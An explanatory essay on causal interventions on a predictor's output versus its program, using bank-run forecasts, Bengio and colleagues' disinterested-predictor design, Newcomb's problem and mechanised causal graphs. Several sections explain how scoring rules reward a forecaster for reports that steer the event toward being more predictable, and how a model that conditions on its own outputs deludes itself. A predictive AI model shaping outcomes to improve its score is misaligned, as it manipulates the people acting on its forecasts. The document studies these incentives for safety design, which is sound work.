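# Intervening on a predictor's output or on its algorithm in causal models

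## Why "the forecast came out differently" has more than one meaning

A predictor is a program that takes an input and returns a forecast, usually the probability of some event. People who read the forecast may act on it in ways that change the event. Causal models are the standard tool for reasoning about this kind of influence, because they let a researcher suppose that one part of a system had been different, hold other parts fixed, and work out what would follow. For a predictor, the usual supposition is that the forecast had come out differently. This could mean that only the number readers see had changed, or that the algorithm that computes it had changed. The ambiguity matters in AI safety, where some designs call for forecasts that have no influence on the events they describe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes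 an AI system whose core only predicts.

### How a forecast changes its own target

The classic case is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes a fictional Last National Bank, which is solvent in 1932 and could have stayed in business for years. A rumor spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms more depositors, and the bank fails within two days because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. Merton calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a false account of a situation that prompts new behavior, which then makes the account true. He thought the pattern was unique to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

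A forecast can also cause its own failure. Merton mentions in a footnote the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people heard it and changed what they did; later authors mostly call it "self-defeating". Both effects can occur in elections. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that a published price can make the outcome it shows as likely even more likely, but can also make it less likely if the favorite's supporters think the race is won and stay home.

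Machine-learning researchers call a forecast performative if it affects its own target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of that literature, gives the example of a program that predicts which students are on course to graduate, and whose predictions determine who gets extra help. The predictions don't change the students' past grades. The program's internal parameters affect graduation only through the predictions, which is called outcome performativity. Most of what follows concerns this kind of influence.

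### Setting a variable and observing it

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. Structural equations specify how each variable depends on its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. If the gas is connected, the gas level equals the knob setting, which ranges from 0 to 3. If someone presses the igniter, the flame equals the gas level. The flame determines how well any meat on the grill cooks. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and meat on the grill, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

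An intervention on a variable replaces that variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low fire with a match, the flame is 1 whatever the gas level is, so the meat comes out rare, and the gas level is still 3. In the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows that point into the flame, so it can affect the meat but not the gas. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(Flame = 1), and writes Pr(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y after someone sets X to x.

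That quantity can differ sharply from the ordinary conditional probability Pr(Y | X = x), which describes what to expect after seeing that X equals x. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman named Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines.

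Seeing Cheryl eat a banana is evidence that she has a potassium deficiency. Days with both a deficiency and a banana make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all days, and days with a banana but no deficiency make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Given the banana, the chance of a deficiency is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and the chance of a migraine is about 0.65. If an observer sees her skip the banana, the chance of a migraine is about 0.12. But if someone makes Cheryl eat a banana regardless of her condition, the banana is no longer evidence about her potassium. The chance of a deficiency stays at 0.2, and the chance of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. It is also 0.26 if someone takes the banana away.

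### Self-consistent forecasts and proper scoring rules

The do-operator makes it possible to say exactly when a performative forecast is right. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast F of an outcome Y correct when

F = P(Y | do(F)).

A forecast F is self-consistent if, once someone announces it and people react, the probability of the outcome is F. It is also called a fixed point, because the function from each announcement to the resulting probability maps F to F.

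Economists once disputed whether self-consistent forecasts of social events exist, meaning forecasts that stay correct after the public reacts to them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) recounts the dispute. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that correct public prediction was impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him with L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that at least one self-consistent forecast exists if the public's reaction varies continuously with the forecast.

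If the true probability does not change continuously with the forecast, there may be no forecast that stays correct once it is announced. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. In their simplified version, distancing always prevents many cases, and without it there are always many. Any forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast leaves it at 1, so every possible announcement is wrong.

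There may also be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a bank run. Readers respond in such a way that the true probability becomes

p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is accurate once the newspaper has printed it. Announcing 0.3 leads to a true probability of about 0.25. Heitzig worries that in such cases accuracy alone does not determine which fixed point to report, and that whatever does determine it also affects whether the bank survives.

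The usual way to reward accuracy, a proper scoring rule, makes this worse. A scoring rule assigns a score based on the forecast and what then happens. It is proper if, whatever the forecaster's true probability q, no report has a higher expected score than q, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The Brier score is a common example. For a yes-or-no event, it gives a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = q.

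The calculus treats q as a constant while p varies. This assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event, as the computer scientist John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. If the forecast does influence the event, q changes with p and the guarantee no longer holds. In the newspaper example, the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 at the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 and 0.24 at 0.6, although all three forecasts are equally honest. Announcing that a run is certain gives the smallest penalty, 0.054, even though that forecast is not a fixed point, because it raises the true probability to 0.946. The expected penalty is lower when the outcome is easier to predict, and here the forecaster can help to produce such an outcome.

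Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with a single fixed point where some other report scores better. They also prove that for smooth reaction functions drawn at random under mild conditions, the best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

### A deterministic program has one output

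All of these calculations vary the forecast freely. In their main text, Boeken and colleagues simplify by letting nothing else in the model influence F, which suits a human expert who could announce any number. But if a deterministic program f returns 0.5 on input x, no correct run of f on x returns 0.2. The same holds for any deterministic causal model without loops. The values that enter from outside fix all the others, so changing one of the others while keeping the outside values the same requires an override somewhere, which the philosopher David Lewis called a small "miracle".

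It is easy to say where to intervene on the grill, because someone can light it with kerosene and a match. This is harder for a program, because it can exist in many copies. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. They say that informal descriptions usually make this obvious, but not in a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Changing one agent's policy could mean changing what the code compiles to in that agent alone, or changing what it compiles to in all cases, which would also change the other agent's policy.

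"The forecast came out differently" could mean three things for a predictor. An instance is a physical machine that runs the predictor's program, and its output register is the place where its forecast appears, such as a screen or a memory cell.

- A register intervention sets one output register to a chosen value while the program behind it computes what it always did.
- A program intervention replaces the program installed in one instance and leaves other instances untouched.
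- A logical intervention supposes that the function f itself returns something else on this input, wherever anyone computes it, including in copies and simulations.

"Algorithm intervention" is an umbrella term for program and logical interventions.

### Two banks with the same program

A small example makes the candidates easier to compare. Banks A and B stand in the same town. Each has a machine that runs the same program f on the same public data x, and each shows the resulting forecast on a display in its lobby. The forecast is the probability of a run on the town's banks this week. Depositors read both displays, and the chance of a run is

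0.1 + 0.4 × (forecast at A) + 0.4 × (forecast at B).

A blank display counts as 0. The blank is the null output, the default value that replaces the forecast in a world where the forecast has no effect. Bengio and colleagues' system similarly releases a "noprediction" symbol when it withholds an answer.

In the graph, f and x each have an arrow to the display at A and another to the display at B, and each display has an arrow to the run. No arrow connects the two displays, and f has no direct arrow to the run. The data x would ordinarily have one, but they stay the same throughout, so the constant 0.1 can absorb their effect.

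As long as nobody interferes, both displays show the same number p, and the chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.8p. A self-consistent forecast must satisfy p = 0.1 + 0.8p, so p = 0.5. Suppose f returns 0.5 on this week's data. The program, like Cheryl's potassium deficiency, is a common cause of two things that do not affect each other. Anyone who sees 0.5 in the lobby of bank A can therefore infer that bank B shows 0.5 as well. Whether a *change* at A should come with a change at B depends on what someone changes.

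The distinction matters first for defining a no-influence predictor, whose target is the outcome in a world where its forecast has no effect. Heitzig objects to such targets because whoever asks for the forecast goes on to read it, so it describes a world that the reader does not live in. Even someone who accepts the target still has to specify which world it refers to. If the display at A is blank and the display at B still shows 0.5, the chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. If both are blank, it is 0.1. Either number could arguably be called the chance of a run without the forecast's influence, but a predictor trained toward 0.3 will give different advice from one trained toward 0.1.

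Which meaning we choose also affects what a predictor could exploit. Suppose a predictor at bank A, whose score depends on whether a run happens, gives a forecast that is higher by 0.1. The chance of a run goes up by 0.04 if only the display at A changes, and by 0.08 if the display at B changes too. Half of that larger effect passes through B's machine, which is in another building and has no cable to A's. The predictor at A can exploit that half only if a different forecast at A also counts as a different forecast at B.

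## Setting the output register while the computation stays fixed

Three equations describe the two banks. Let R stand for the number on the display at bank A and S for the number at bank B:

R = f(x)

S = f(x)

chance of a run = 0.1 + 0.4R + 0.4S

A register intervention at bank A, do(R = r), replaces the first equation with R = r, which cuts the arrows from f and x into A's display. The program still computes 0.5 on this week's data, bank B still shows 0.5, and the chance of a run becomes 0.3 + 0.4r. If r is 0.5, nothing changes. If r is 0.6, the chance rises by 0.04 to 0.54, and this increase comes from A's display alone.

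*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an espresso machine's barometer. Forcing it to 0 does not change the pressure in the boiler. Similarly, forcing a forecast display does not change the data or the program, but it changes what happens afterwards because people act on what the display shows.

### Seeing a forecast and setting one

So far, the data x have stayed the same. Suppose instead that there are two equally common kinds of week. In a calm week, the constant in the last equation is 0.04 and f returns 0.2. In a troubled week, the constant is 0.16 and f returns 0.8. Each forecast is self-consistent when both banks show it, since 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8.

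A visitor who sees 0.8 at bank A learns that the week is troubled and that bank B also shows 0.8, so she puts the chance of a run at 0.8. A technician who forces A's display to 0.8 without looking at anything learns neither fact. He still considers a calm week and a troubled one equally likely, so the constant averages 0.1, B's forecast averages 0.5, and he puts the chance of a run at 0.1 + 0.32 + 0.2 = 0.62. The visitor's estimate is 0.18 higher, of which 0.06 comes from learning about the data and 0.12 from learning what the same program shows at B. Even a visitor who already knew the data could learn from the display what f returns on them, if she had not run the program herself.

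Asking in hindsight what would have followed from a different forecast requires a third calculation. Kaddour and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which is to infer the background conditions from what happened, replace the equation, and recompute. If the visitor has seen 0.8 and wonders what would have followed had A's display read 0.2, she keeps the troubled week and the 0.8 at bank B, and gets 0.16 + 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.56. The technician, who has seen nothing, would expect 0.38 after forcing the display to 0.2.

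Confusing these calculations can lead someone to choose an inaccurate forecast. Suppose the manager of bank A does not know what kind of week it is and tests candidate forecasts by conditioning on each. The chance of a run is 0.2 given a display of 0.2 and 0.8 given a display of 0.8, so both candidates look accurate, even though the display can't change whether the week is calm or troubled. If he instead calculates what happens when he sets the display, 0.2 leads to a 0.38 chance of a run and 0.8 leads to a 0.62 chance. The only display that matches the resulting chance of a run is 0.5.

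### A model that takes its own output for evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this kind of mistake self-delusion. They study sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The mistake can occur when a model generates some of the items itself and then treats them as observations.

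Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The model works perfectly as a predictor. When the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, so the model gives the prize probability 1.

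Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about the prize's location, so it picks each box with probability 1/2. If it picks box 1 and conditions on that choice as it did on the expert's, it again assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the true probability is 1/2. The same error would occur with box 2. Ortega and colleagues get the right answer by treating the model's own choice as do(box 1), which cuts the arrow from the prize's location to the choice. The probability that the prize is in box 1 then stays at 1/2.

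Under Bayes' rule, conditioning on a choice multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the expert would have made that choice if the hypothesis were true. Intervening leaves that factor out. Their second example illustrates the difference with a row of five slot machines. One machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Suppose the model, which doesn't know which machine is best, tries machine 3 and wins nothing. With the expert's factor included, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Without that factor, it falls to about 0.08.

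Ortega and colleagues ran the model six times, for twenty rounds each. In three runs, the model conditioned on its own choices. One of these runs played a wrong machine in 19 of the 20 rounds, another played a different wrong machine in 14, and the third found the best machine. In the other three runs, the model treated its choices as interventions, and by the end all three played the best machine almost exclusively. Six short runs only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic above explains it.

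They imagine a language model acting as a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying that the menu is tacos. The assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. It treats its own earlier sentence as though someone who knew the menu had written it. They also warn that a model retrained on its own text would confirm its own biases.

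Conditioning on the model's choice gives the same result as intervening on it if the model can see where the prize is, because the choice then adds no information about the location. If someone placed the prize according to which box the model had picked, the causal arrow would run from the choice to the location, and do(box 1) would make the prize certain.

Heitzig points out that setting a report and conditioning on it also give the same result when someone supplies hypothetical reports to the predictor from outside, as plain inputs. They differ only if the predictor models the process that generates its own report. At bank A, if a lottery chose the number on the display, seeing 0.8 would reveal nothing about the week or about bank B. The visitor learned something because she could trace the number back to f and x.

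### The trained predictor and the released forecast

Bengio and colleagues build this reading into their design by using separate symbols for what the system computes and what it releases. Q is the trained predictor. Given a query (x, y) about the probability of y in context x, it returns a number Q(y | x). Q̃ is the deployed output, which for each query is either the number the system releases or the "noprediction" symbol. The Scaffold, which is ordinary computer code, calls Q and selects what to release. Q̃ therefore corresponds to the output register, and the design allows it to differ from Q.

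The intervention do(Q̃(y | x) = q) sets the release for one query to q and leaves the rule for every other query unchanged. Bengio and colleagues require Q to give probabilities under such interventions, for instance the probability of a run if the system releases 0.6. They allow the intervention to change Q's probabilities for future variables, such as how depositors behave, but not for past ones, such as last month's withdrawals. This rules out inferring, as the visitor does, that the week was already troubled because the forecast is 0.8.

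Setting A's release leaves bank B's display unchanged because the causal graph has no arrow from A's release to B's display. The condition alone does not determine this, since B's display this week also lies in the future. If a single system fed both screens, there would be only one release, and setting it would change both displays.

Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching Q the difference by training it on statements in do-notation, along with toy cases in which a forecast affects its target. Ortega and colleagues similarly recommend treating an item and its intervened version as different symbols, so a history of three yes-or-no items has 64 possible versions instead of 8. Bengio and colleagues also block any learning signal from passing back through Q̃ into Q, as part of a training scheme that never rewards a forecast for its consequences.

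Q's training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a fixed prior P on a fixed dataset D. For a query it is

P(y | x, D),

which is a single number as long as x and D together have positive prior probability. A self-consistent forecast appears on both sides of its own equation, which is why there can be several or none. The posterior has no such equation to satisfy. Bengio and colleagues allow only causal models in which releases cannot be causes of the training data, and they keep the results of releases out of the current training run. Those results may enter a larger dataset for the next one. At the banks, the question "what is the chance of a run if A shows r?" has exactly one answer for each r. The circularity begins only when someone has to decide which r to show.

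The formal argument has a gap, which they acknowledge. They define the posterior over a language that does not include do-statements, so their model does not yet strictly contain the interventional questions that Q must answer. They sketch a repair that treats an intervention as conditioning on a variable that encodes how outcomes respond, and they leave the details to later work.

### Who chooses the forecast

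For a release that takes its own effects into account, Bengio and colleagues state the constraint

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

This is the condition for a self-consistent forecast, but with Q's probability instead of the true one. At bank A, with B's display at 0.5, the constraint is q = 0.3 + 0.4q, whose only solution is q = 0.5.

Other cases have many solutions. In one of their examples, a point moves left or right along a line, and the probability of a step to the right equals the released forecast whenever that forecast lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, and the Scaffold must pick one by explicit criteria that people can audit. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the solution with the lowest predicted probability of harm. In the newspaper example, a Scaffold that counts a bank run as harm would print 0.1 rather than 0.6 or 0.9. Bengio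 and colleagues accept these choices by the Scaffold because the preference is written down where people can inspect it, rather than hidden inside Q.

If there is no solution, the Scaffold can release a number that approximately minimizes the gap between the two sides of the constraint. In the social-distancing example, a forecast of 0.5 leaves the true probability of many cases at 1, a gap of 0.5. A forecast of 0.51 triggers distancing and lowers that probability to 0, a gap of 0.51. Strict minimization therefore selects 0.5 and the outbreak happens, even though a forecast with a gap only 0.01 larger would have prevented it. Approximate minimization allows either forecast, so here too a further criterion is needed to choose between them.

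Heitzig observes that this design moves the problem of multiple answers from the Predictor to the Scaffold. He proposes releasing a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines in advance. In a version for simple cases, the set is an interval from the probability with no answer to the self-consistent forecast that repeated updating from there would reach. For bank A, with B's display at 0.5, the blank gives 0.3. Feeding each result back in gives 0.42, then 0.468, and so on toward 0.5, so the answer would be "between 0.3 and 0.5".

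Besides choosing among solutions, the Scaffold can refuse to answer, using a check called the Guardrail. The Guardrail compares the log-odds of a harmful event if the system releases q with the log-odds if it releases nothing. (The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).) If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the number. Suppose the harmful event is a run and the threshold is 1. Showing 0.5 at bank A instead of a blank raises the chance of a run from 0.3 to 0.5, an increase of 0.85 in log-odds, so the system releases the number. If the same release fed both screens, the chance would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, an increase of 2.2, and the system would withhold it. The decision therefore depends on how much is causally downstream of the variable that the intervention sets.

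Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single predictor and leave interacting ones to future work. The bank example shows one way interaction can cause errors. Suppose both banks run such a system and, under each system's Q, the other bank will show 0.3. Each system then solves q = 0.22 + 0.4q and releases about 0.37. The chance of a run is now about 0.39, so both releases are wrong, although each satisfies its own constraint. The constraint does not correct the error in each Q about what the other bank will show.

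### A small miracle or an ordinary fault

Setting the display to 0.6 when f(x) = 0.5 is an example of what Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, called a small miracle. His example is Richard Nixon pressing the nuclear button. If the world is deterministic and its laws have no exceptions, a world in which Nixon presses the button must differ from ours at every earlier time. Lewis preferred to imagine a world that matches ours until shortly before the press, departs from it through a small, local violation of the laws, and obeys the laws from then on. Intervening on the register similarly introduces a violation at the last step, between the program and the screen.

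But a display can be wrong without any violation of natural law, for example because a cable has come loose or a technician has left a test pattern on the screen. The equation R = f(x) assumes the machine is working, and a fuller version would add "unless there is a fault". Setting the display to 0.6 then represents a week in which a fault happened to produce 0.6. In a deterministic world that fault has its own causes, so either the cable's past was different or a small miracle happened there. In both cases, the program, the data and the mathematical fact that f(x) = 0.5 stay the same.

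A fault counts as an intervention on A's display only if it is independent of the other causes in the model and affects the bank run only through the display. A power failure that garbles the display would not qualify if it also darkened the lobby and frightened the depositors, nor would a bug in the shared software that also corrupted the display at bank B.

Depositors may also notice that something is wrong. Dohrn (2019) recounts Lewis's point that any normal event leaves many varied traces, which only a big miracle could suppress. A computation that returned 0.5 leaves its result in memory, perhaps in a log, and on the display at bank B. A small break at A's screen removes none of these. Suppose that depositors who see 0.6 in one lobby and 0.5 in the other suspect tampering, and that this suspicion alone adds 0.1 to the chance of a run. Setting A's display to 0.6 now makes the chance of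 a run 0.64. That is the right answer for a tampered display but not for a week in which the program itself forecast 0.6, because both displays would then show 0.6 and the chance of a run would be 0.58.

An extra term in the equation for the run can represent readers' suspicion without changing the definition of the intervention. The problem is also smaller in Bengio and colleagues' design, because informed readers know that the Scaffold chooses the released number and that this number need not equal Q's direct answer. When the constraint holds, a reader who asks Q what will follow from the release gets the same number back, so she finds no discrepancy. The problem remains for candidate numbers that do not satisfy the constraint. If readers could check those, part of the predicted effect would be their reaction to the discrepancy.

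### Whether real outputs are ever interventions

Philosophers have argued about the status of actual choices mostly in connection with Newcomb's problem. A predictor put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The player may take the closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is evidence that the million is there but does not cause it to be there. Evidential decision theorists evaluate each choice by the outcomes it is evidence for, while causal decision theorists evaluate it by the outcomes it would cause.

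Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, trace much of the dispute to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Stern reports in *Decision and Intervention* that, on their account, the two camps share normative principles but disagree about whether an intervention occurs when someone decides. Hitchcock later extended the proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*.

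Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that such interventions may not exist. In a causal model, an intervention on a choice needs a cause of that choice that is independent of the causes already in the model. If the player's disposition fully determines what she does, there is no such cause, yet she still faces a decision, as does a robot. The objection also applies to a deterministic predictor. When bank A's machine works normally, f and x completely determine its display, so its real output is never an intervention in this sense.

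To make a forecast, a modeler can replace f(x) with r in the equations even if no machine will ever show r. Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, shows that in causal models without loops, intervening gives the same probabilities as imaging. Imaging moves the probability of each possible world to the most similar world in which the supposition is true. When the technician supposes that A shows 0.8, the probability of the calm-week worlds moves to calm-week worlds with 0.8 on A's display, so calm weeks keep their total probability of one half. If r is the number the program actually returns, the replacement changes nothing, so a correct prediction of what would follow from setting the display to 0.5 is also correct when the program itself puts 0.5 there.

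Uncertainty about the causal model raises a different problem, which Schwarz credits to Stern. Suppose someone gives two models equal credence. In one, an intervention and a case of cancer each have probability 0.9, and in the other each has probability 0.1. Neither affects the other in either model. Learning that the intervention took place is still evidence of cancer, because it raises the credence in the first model from 0.5 to 0.9 and therefore the probability of cancer from 0.5 to 0.82. Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) avoids this by working out the effects of an act separately within each causal model and then averaging them using the original credences. Bengio and colleagues' rule about the past has the same effect, because they count the causal models among the past variables. Supposing a release therefore must not change the probabilities Q assigns to the models.

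Schwarz concludes that once this repair is in place, interventions are no longer needed. In Newcomb's problem, one can treat "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as two causal hypotheses, condition on the plain act within each, and get the causal theorist's advice to take both boxes. This method can fail for a deterministic program. For bank A, it would mean conditioning on a display of 0.8 within the hypothesis that the week is calm. If the modeler is certain that the machine works, that combination has probability zero, so the conditional probability is undefined. Replacing the equation still gives an answer, 0.04 + 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.44. The modeler therefore needs either to use the do-operator or to assign some small probability to faults.

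That allowance leads to Schwarz's remaining objection. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the player's muscles sometimes determine which boxes she takes. These fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense, but they are not her doing, and he argues that it would be wrong to judge her options by them. Similarly, a flipped bit that puts 0.6 on A's display is not the predictor's doing. We can use it to calculate how depositors would respond to a 0.6, since they respond to the display, but we can learn much less from it about what would happen if the predictor itself behaved differently. A developer who wanted the predictor at bank A to forecast 0.6 would install a different program.

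## Replacing the program: mechanism nodes in causal graphs

So far, the program at bank A appears only as the function f in the equation R = f(x), which a register intervention deletes. To work out what would happen if a developer installed a different program, the modeler has to make the program a variable.

To represent replacing a program, a mechanised causal graph gives every ordinary variable one extra parent, called its mechanism node, whose value is the rule by which the variable depends on its other parents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) developed these graphs to model systems that contain decision-makers. The statistician Philip Dawid had drawn similar nodes in 2002, but he did not study arrows between them. An arrow from one mechanism node to another means that changing the first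 rule would change the second.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse will choose left. The graph therefore has an arrow from the rule that places the cheese to the rule by which the mouse chooses. It also has an arrow from the rule for slipping to the mouse's rule, because if the ice usually sent the mouse the wrong way, the mouse would do better to choose the side without the cheese.

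### Building the graph for one bank

The graph for bank A starts with the ordinary variables: the data x, the display R and the run. One arrow leads from x to R and another from R to the run. Bank B's display S has the same two kinds of arrow.

Each of these variables then gets a mechanism node. For A's display, this is the program installed in A's machine, which we can call M. Its value is a whole function from data to forecasts, and at present that function is f. The program in B's machine is N, which also equals f. The mechanism node of the run is the depositors' way of reacting, which the numbers 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 sum up. The mechanism node of the data is whatever process makes some weeks calm and others troubled. The equations for the displays become

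R = M(x)

S = N(x).

In the earlier graph, f was a single node with arrows to both displays. The new graph has a program node for each bank, and the two programs agree because a vendor sent both banks the same file. The program intervention do(M = h) replaces A's program with h. It cuts the arrow from the vendor's file to A's program and leaves B's program unchanged.

The last step is to add the arrows between rules. If depositors notice over several months that A's program exaggerates, and learn to discount it, an arrow runs from M to their rule for reacting. If the vendor retunes the program whenever depositors start to react differently, an arrow runs the other way. The ordinary part of the graph cannot contain loops, but Hammond and colleagues allow them among mechanism nodes because decision-makers often adapt to each other. An outcome of such a model is a set of mutually consistent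 rules, and there may be several such sets or none.

What the modeler counts as the predictor determines whether M has any incoming arrows. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat does not adapt, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different one. Similarly, a frozen program cannot adapt to the depositors, but a program together with the developers who retrain it can.

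Suppose a developer installs h, which returns 0.1 more than f on every input. A's display now reads 0.6, B's still reads 0.5, and the chance of a run is 0.54. Setting the register to 0.6 gave the same result, but replacing the program leaves the arrow from x to R in place. Because h returns 0.3 in a calm week and 0.9 in a troubled one, a visitor who knows the program can still tell from the display which kind of week it is, which she can't do if a technician has forced the display to 0.6.

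A developer could also install a program that returns 0.6 whatever the data. The display would then look exactly as it does after a register intervention. Kenton and colleagues note that one can regard setting an ordinary variable as changing its mechanism while confining the effects to that variable. The two interventions can therefore differ only in what the program influences by routes other than the register.

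### Setting a choice and setting a rule

In Newcomb's problem, this difference reverses the best choice. MacDermott and colleagues draw a graph with the player's choice, the prediction and the payoff, and assume that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. The choice and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff, but neither has an arrow to the other. The player's decision rule has an arrow to her choice and another to the predictor's prediction rule.

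Setting the choice cuts the arrow from the player's rule to her choice and leaves her rule and the prediction unchanged. If the closed box contains the million with probability q, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × q on average. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

Setting her rule changes the prediction as well. If the rule is to take one box, the closed box is full 99 percent of the time and she gets $990,000 on average. If the rule is to take both, the closed box is full 1 percent of the time and she gets $11,000 on average. Intervening on the rule means supposing that she already had it when the predictor studied her, so her choice does not have to influence the past.

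Setting the rule changes only what depends on it. In MacDermott and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma between two copies, changing one agent's policy alone has no effect on the other's, so betrayal is still the better choice. Likewise, when a developer replaces the program at bank A, bank B's program stays the same.

### An auditor who tests the program

At the banks, nothing has yet responded to A's program except A's display. Suppose now that an auditor runs A's program on data from a hundred past weeks and publishes the average forecast, T. Depositors read it in the newspaper, and it adds 0.2 times its value to the chance of a run:

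chance of a run = 0.1 + 0.4R + 0.4S + 0.2T.

Suppose f is installed and the auditor's average is 0.5, the same as this week's displays. The chance of a run is then 0.6, so 0.5 is no longer a self-consistent forecast, but this example is about how much the chance changes.

The auditor's number has its own mechanism node, which is the auditor's rule for what to publish. The program M has an arrow to this node, because a different program would lead the auditor to publish a different number. The display R has no arrow to this node.

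If a technician forces A's display up by 0.1, the auditor's number stays at 0.5 and the chance of a run rises by 0.04, to 0.64. If a developer installs h in time for the auditor's tests, the display and the auditor's number both rise by 0.1. The chance of a run then rises by 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, to 0.66, although nobody has intervened on bank B. The additional 0.02 does not pass through A's display, so the chance of a run would still rise to 0.62 if the developer installed h while a technician held the display at 0.5.

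The auditor's number must depend on the program rather than on this week's display, or the example could become circular. Suppose A's program took the auditor's number as an input, returned 0 if that number was above 0.5, and returned 1 otherwise. No auditor could then correctly announce this week's display. MacDermott and colleagues discuss the same problem in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where a player can resolve to take one box exactly when she sees that the million is missing. They avoid it by making the prediction depend on what the player's rule would have her do if she saw a full box. Similarly, the auditor can truthfully report that A's program would return 1 if given 0.3.

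### Who knows about the change

Hammond and colleagues show that the effect of an intervention can depend greatly on whether it comes before or after people settle on their policies. In their example, a worker decides whether to go to university before applying for a job at a firm. Half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy. Getting the job adds 5 to a worker's utility, while going to university subtracts 1 for a hard-working person and 2 for a lazy one. The firm wants hard workers, but its automated hiring system can observe only whether an applicant has a degree. In one equilibrium, all workers go to university and the system hires only graduates.

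Now suppose a lottery sends a random half of the workers to university. If the hiring system keeps its old rule, only graduates get jobs, and a worker's average payoff is 1.75. If the firm knows about the lottery before it settles on a rule, it knows that a degree provides no information about the applicant. Hiring a random worker is better for the firm than rejecting one, so it hires everyone, and the average payoff is 4.25. Hammond and colleagues stress that the difference comes from what the agents know when they decide, rather than from the order of events.

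*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends this to changes that only some agents know about. In its procedure, the least informed agents settle on their rules first, then the changes they cannot see are made, and then the better informed agents respond.

The same procedure works for the people who read forecasts. Suppose a developer installs h at bank A.

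- If neither the auditor nor the depositors find out in time, the auditor's old number stands and the chance of a run rises by 0.04, as it would after a register intervention.
- If the auditor tests the new program and the depositors go on reading both numbers as before, the chance rises by 0.06.
- If the depositors also learn that the program now runs 0.1 too high, and subtract 0.1 from A's display and from the auditor's number, the chance does not rise at all.

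The developer does the same thing in each case, so a figure such as 0.06 is ambiguous until someone specifies who knows about the new program.

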